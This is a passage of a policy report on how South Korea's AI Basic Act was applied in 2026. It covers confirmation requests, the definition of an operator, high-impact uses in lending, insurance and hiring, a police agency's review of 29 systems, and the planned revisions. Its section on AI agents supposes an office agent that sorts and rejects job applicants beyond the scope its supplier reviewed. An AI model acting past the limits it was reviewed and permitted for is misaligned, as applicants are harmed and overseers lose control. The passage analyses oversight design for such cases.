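The duties themselves have applied since 22 January 2026. A company whose system kills or seriously injures someone would be unwise to assume that its case won't count as exceptional. The injured person could presumably also sue under ordinary civil law and use the lack of a risk plan as evidence against the company.

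### Too weak or too burdensome?

The ministry argues for minimum regulation because the industry is young and needs time to learn the rules. Digital Today says the grace period is meant to soften the regulatory shock and let the market adapt. Some leniency was fair because the final guidance came so late, and large fines might have driven startups away from health care and education.

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) criticises the Act's regulatory triggers as blunt. It recommends that the National Assembly narrow the definitions and that the ministry avoid undue burdens. Taking all 65 questions seriously is a real burden for a small company. Low fines don't reduce that burden, but they do make it cheaper to ignore the questions, which gives careless companies an advantage over careful ones.

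The civil society groups that found the regulation too weak make their strongest case about remedies. Notice goes to users, and the Ministry of Science and ICT treats explanations and compensation mainly as users' rights too. An affected person who is not a user often has to rely on other laws. The ministry points out that the Personal Information Protection Act lets people refuse a fully automated decision that seriously affects them, or demand an explanation. The credit information law gives borrowers further rights to an explanation and an objection.

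The ministry's comparison lists no equivalent of the credit law for job applicants. If a recruiter approves the AI's ranking without much thought, the decision may no longer count as fully automated, and the applicant may lose the privacy law's protection even though the tool is still high-impact. Larger fines would not solve this, because they go to the state. The applicant needs to know that the employer used the tool, and needs a right to an explanation from someone who can change the result.

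## Confirmation requests, disputed cases and the planned revision, January to December 2026

An operator that has reviewed its system and still cannot tell whether it is high-impact can ask the ministry for an official answer through a confirmation request.

### How a confirmation request works

Article 33 lets the operator request confirmation of whether an AI system is high-impact, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). A job applicant who suspects that a ranking tool is high-impact has no right to ask, and neither does an employer that only uses the tool.

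The procedure has four steps:

1. The operator reviews its system and reaches its own conclusion.
2. It applies online and attaches documents, including a description of the product or service and an outline of the training data.
3. The ministry examines the application and may consult an expert committee.
4. The ministry replies within 30 days. It can extend this once, by another 30 days, if it tells the operator in writing why and for how long.

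A deployer that expects to request confirmation should get the outline of the training data when it buys the system, because the outline usually has to come from the developer.

The committee is optional and advises the minister, who gives the answer. Baker Botts notes that the guideline's procedure "can draw on" such a committee. Outside advice should help most in areas such as nuclear safety or medicine, where a ministry for science and telecommunications has less expertise.

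The 30-day limit was already in the draft decree of November 2025, as The Asia Business Daily reported. The procedure was one of five issues on which the ministry received significant comment, according to MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025). Sixty days is a long wait for a startup that changes its product every week, and Lee Keun-woo advises companies to include the wait in their launch schedule. Article 33 requires a review before launch but does not require the ministry to have answered, so an operator can probably launch while it waits. If it does, it risks that its system is high-impact and that the duties already apply.

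Those duties follow from the definition in the Act rather than from the ministry's answer, but an operator told that its system is high-impact has no excuse for ignoring them. An answer that the system is not high-impact is very useful in practice, because the ministry also conducts the investigations and would struggle to justify fining a company that relied on its written answer. It offers less protection in court, where an injured patient could still argue that the ministry misread the Act. Either answer covers only the use that the operator described.

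Companies that sell to the government could confuse the request with the confirmation scheme for AI products and services in public procurement, which an amendment created in July 2026. The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook points out in 정 that the two are separate, so a product that has passed the procurement scheme may still be high-impact.

The ministry does not appear to have published the number of confirmation requests or any of its answers. An answer about one hospital's triage software would help other companies that make such software. The ministry could publish short summaries without names or trade secrets.

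### The support desk

The ministry and specialist agencies also run a support desk that gives companies free advice. The desk can help a company do its own review, but Lee Keun-woo warns in 정 that it does not decide whether a system is high-impact. A reassuring reply from the desk is little more than evidence that the company took care.

The desk had received 461 online consultations by late September 2026, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). The most common subject was transparency, with 212 consultations (46 percent), followed by whether a system is high-impact, with 117 (25 percent).

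The counts show that companies were still asking about the test eight months after the Act took effect. They don't show how many companies asked, since one company can ask several times, or how many of the systems turned out to be high-impact. They also leave out companies that have never looked at the law. The transparency rules apply to generative AI services of every kind, while the high-impact test matters mainly to companies working in or near the ten areas. The 117 questions about the test may therefore come from a much smaller group, so the larger number for transparency doesn't mean that those rules are harder to understand.

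About 14 questions a month is not a heavy load, but few people work on the subject. *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"* (최, 2026) reported from a parliamentary audit on 15 October that all eight National Information Society Agency employees who work on high-impact AI also have other jobs. The agency's plan puts the share of this work at about 30 percent. If that means 30 percent of each person's time, the eight equal about 2.4 full-time staff, for work that also includes supporting impact assessments and preparing inspections. The agency's head, Kim Hyung-chul, promised to consider adding staff.

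More staff could answer questions faster, but they would still have to interpret the same vague words. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, argues in 조 that people can reasonably disagree about what a "serious effect" is. Seon wants the criteria in a statute or binding decree so that companies can predict the result. The decree already lists factors to weigh, so new text would help only if it were closer to a threshold, such as a type of decision that always qualifies. The drawback is that mistakes in binding rules take longer to correct than mistakes in the guideline, which the ministry revised a week after releasing it.

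### A lender that uses its own model

Some disputes are about who counts as an operator, a question that comes before the two-step test. At a forum on AI law and policy in Seoul on 16 November 2026, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, raised the case of a financial company that screens loan applications with a model it built itself.

Such a lender could argue that it provides loans, not AI. It keeps its model in-house, so it does not provide AI to others as a developer does, and it is not a deployer because nobody supplied the model. On this reading, it would have no duties as an operator, even though its model determines who can buy a home. Kang called this reading out of line with reality, according to *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026).

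Applicants would lose the advance notice that AI is screening them. Kang stressed that they need this notice before they can challenge a result or seek a remedy. A borrower who assumes that a loan officer made the decision may not think to use the rights in the credit information law. The lender would also be exempt from the duties on risk management and human oversight, which protect applicants whether or not they complain.

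The lender's argument has some support. Lee Kwang-wook notes in 정 that a company does not become a deployer just because its staff use AI for internal work, such as summarising documents. The notice and labelling rules also exempt AI that an operator uses only internally. But sending a customer a refusal is very different from summarising documents for staff.

The arguments against exempting lenders that build their own models are stronger. The Act names loan screening as an example of high-impact use, which would make little sense if any lender could avoid the duties by building its own model. The exemption would also give lenders a reason to build models in-house, with no benefit to borrowers, because a lender that bought the same model from a supplier would look much more like a deployer. Shin & Kim also gives the example of a firm that offers loan screening with its own generative AI,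 and treats that firm as both developer and deployer.

Kang did not claim that in-house AI is exempt, and proposed ruling out that reading by specifying who counts as an operator and what each one must do. The ministry could give its own view in the guideline, which would discourage most lenders from relying on that reading. But only the National Assembly can change the definitions, and a lender facing an order to withdraw its model might still take the point to court.

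Industry also wants clarity about in-house AI. In October, the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, sent the ministry 19 requests for changes, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (2026). The first is to treat AI for internal work differently from services for outside customers. This request covers only AI that is not high-impact, so the federation did not ask for the exemption that Kang fears.

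It also asked the ministry to treat AI shared among affiliated companies as internal, provided the companies meet security and management conditions. Because affiliates are separate legal persons, a holding company that builds a loan-screening model for its subsidiary bank arguably provides AI to another company, which would make the holding company a developer and the bank a deployer. If the bank built the same model itself, it could make the lender's argument, though borrowers would hardly notice the difference.

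### Insurance, investing and personnel decisions

A company that accepts it is an operator may still be unsure whether its use of AI is on the list. Kang asked whether the area that covers hiring and loan screening also includes automated investing, setting insurance premiums and personnel decisions after hiring.

Insurance pricing seems closer to the examples in the Act than automated investing does, because a model that sets a premium assesses a person, as a model that sets an interest rate does. A small adjustment to the price of travel insurance is less likely to have a serious effect. Software that trades shares can have a large effect by losing a client's savings, but it assesses shares rather than the client. A tool that decides which clients may take large risks would be closer to the Act's examples.

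Kang asked for the law to specify which tasks it covers, so that companies can predict whether a service is high-impact, but did not want all of these services included. Meanwhile, some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" group for services that may not be high-impact but could still harm consumers. This is sensible, since a company that already manages the risks of its pricing model will have less to do if the ministry later decides that the model is high-impact.

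A bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other lawmakers would extend the high-impact category to AI that significantly affects job assignment, the allocation of tasks or personnel management, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. It would cover people who provide labour without being employees, which could matter to delivery riders who get their jobs from an app. Lee Keun-woo thinks the present wording may already include appraisals and promotions. If it does, the bill would mainly remove doubt about those and add the daily allocation of work, where many small decisions can together have a large effect on a worker's income. Workers might still not learn about the AI, because the notice would usually go to the employer, as it does in hiring.

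The government's guidance excludes AI used as a research and development tool from the high-impact duties, but the federation says companies cannot tell whether this covers software that searches for drug candidates or predicts toxicity. It wants the ministry to list software that predicts toxicity before clinical trials as an example of AI that is not high-impact. That seems reasonable as long as drugs still go through further tests before any patient takes them, but less so if companies use the prediction to skip some of those tests. The federation also asked for a single contact point where companies could get the views of both the health ministry and the drug regulator.

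### AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks on a user's behalf, often in many steps and with access to other software. At the November forum, Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, argued that the Act does not adequately address responsibility when an agent causes harm.

An agent can make and act on a series of decisions within seconds, so it is hard to find out afterwards which step went wrong. Jung proposed separating the roles of the model's developer and the companies that assemble and run the service, and keeping records that let investigators reconstruct an accident. A model may also work properly when the developer supplies it but become faulty after an update or further training. Jung wants lawmakers to consider how to divide responsibility in that case.

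Human oversight of agents also needs a different design. If a person checks only the finished work, the agent may already have sent the money or deleted the file, but requiring approval for every step leaves little point in having an agent. Jung suggested deciding in advance which actions need approval before the agent takes them and which it can take alone. For example, a payment above a set amount could need approval, while looking up a price would not.

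Agents also complicate the review before launch, because an operator has to judge uses it may not have chosen. Suppose a company sells an office agent for booking meetings and sorting email, and a customer tells the agent to sort job applications and reject the weakest half. The agent is now doing high-impact work, though the supplier's review may have covered only scheduling. The supplier could forbid such uses in its contract or block them in the software. 안 reports that Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and eleven others introduced a bill in June that would require operators to set the limits of an agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. That would help with security and malfunctions, but it might not prevent high-impact uses like this one, because an agent with permission to read email can also read job applications.

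Jung also wanted victims to be compensated, perhaps by linking the Act to existing liability law and insurance, but warned against adding rules just because someone expects a problem. Jung said lawmakers should first assess what a rule would cost and how much risk it would remove.

Companies still have few court decisions to guide them. Yoo Chang-ha, a lawyer at the firm LIN, told a seminar on 27 November that a class action over harm from high-impact AI is a bigger danger to companies than the 30 million won fine, according to *AI 사고, 집단소송으로 번질 수도…CEO가 직접 챙겨야* (이, 2026). That danger depends on whether the National Assembly extends class actions, which it is still discussing. Yoo expects courts to ask whether the company named someone responsible, carried out checks and kept written records.

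### The police agency's 29 systems

The National Police Agency and ThinkforBL, a company that specialises in AI reliability, reviewed the risk level of 29 AI systems that the agency was using or planned to introduce. The project ran from July to 26 October 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *경찰청, AI 기획부터 운영까지 위험 관리* (2026).

The agency now plans to check whether AI is suitable before ordering a system, test reliability during development and inspect the system in use. Riskier systems get stricter controls, and the agency can suspend one if a serious problem arises. It also records the reasons for its decisions, so that a new official can apply the same standards.

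There is no sign that the review used the guideline's criteria. ZDNet Korea lists South Korean AI law, the EU's AI Act, ISO standards and the US standards institute NIST's risk management framework, but not the guideline. The review uses the term "high-risk AI" for systems that can seriously affect people's life, safety or fundamental rights. This is close to the second condition in the South Korean Act, but the coverage does not mention the Act's ten areas. The October announcement did not include results for individual systems. The agency planned to release the final report in November.

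Reviewing all 29 systems, whatever their area, helps the police because software can be rated as risky even if it falls outside the Act's narrow area for criminal investigation. A program that decides where to send patrols, for example, might fall outside that area.

The agency must also prepare for a separate act on AI and data in public administration, which from February 2027 will require public bodies to assess the impact of their AI and plan how to manage its risks. Public bodies should have less room to make the lender's argument, because the act applies to them whether or not they provide AI. A police force, for example, could not avoid this duty by saying that it provides policing and not AI. The interior ministry planned to issue guidance on these assessments by December 2026.

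ThinkforBL says the police are the first public body using high-risk AI to build such a system, a claim to treat with some caution because the police are its customer. The company's head, Park Ji-hwan, also said that some other agencies are thinking of using less AI to avoid regulation. That would mean the rules are working if the agencies drop unsafe systems, but the public would lose out if they drop useful ones to save paperwork.

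### The planned revision

서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026) reported on 17 September that the government had started to revise the determination guideline and the duties guideline. The government aims to publish the new versions in January 2027, or by the middle of that year at the latest. It hopes the revision will reduce confusion in fields such as health care and transport.

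January 2027 is also the earliest the grace period can end. If the revision is delayed until June and the ministry does not extend the grace period, companies could face investigations for months under guidance that the ministry is already replacing. An extension would avoid this, but it would also give careless companies more time with little to fear.

The notice on operators' duties is also late. The ministry published a draft for comment in March 2026, but the federation complained in October that the ministry still had not issued the final version. Companies therefore had a detailed guideline on duties but no final notice.

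The revised guidelines could settle several of the disputed cases by adding examples on insurance pricing, toxicity prediction or agents. Some of the federation's other requests need changes to binding rules. The federation wants a company that turns an ordinary office model into a high-impact service to take over responsibility for managing the risks, which is close to the ministry's existing view. It also wants to replace the duty to publish safety measures with a duty on developers to give deployers the information. Deployers need that information, but they can get it without ending publication, which would leave rejected applicants without access to it.

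Changes to the Act itself are also likely. On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee decided that the government should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before it writes new ones, except in defence and national security (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). On 16 November, the day of the forum, the government said it would improve the Act to support innovation by companies, according to a headline in ZDNet Korea. That suggests lighter duties more than broader ones, but it is unclear whether the government wants to change the definition of high-impact AI or of an operator.

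Lawmakers introduced nine amendment bills of their own between 22 June and 3 August alone, some to protect workers and children and others to relax the labelling rules. Even if the National Assembly agrees on a new definition, companies will need time to adapt to it, so those that the ministry investigates in early 2027 will probably have to defend the reviews they did under the current definition.
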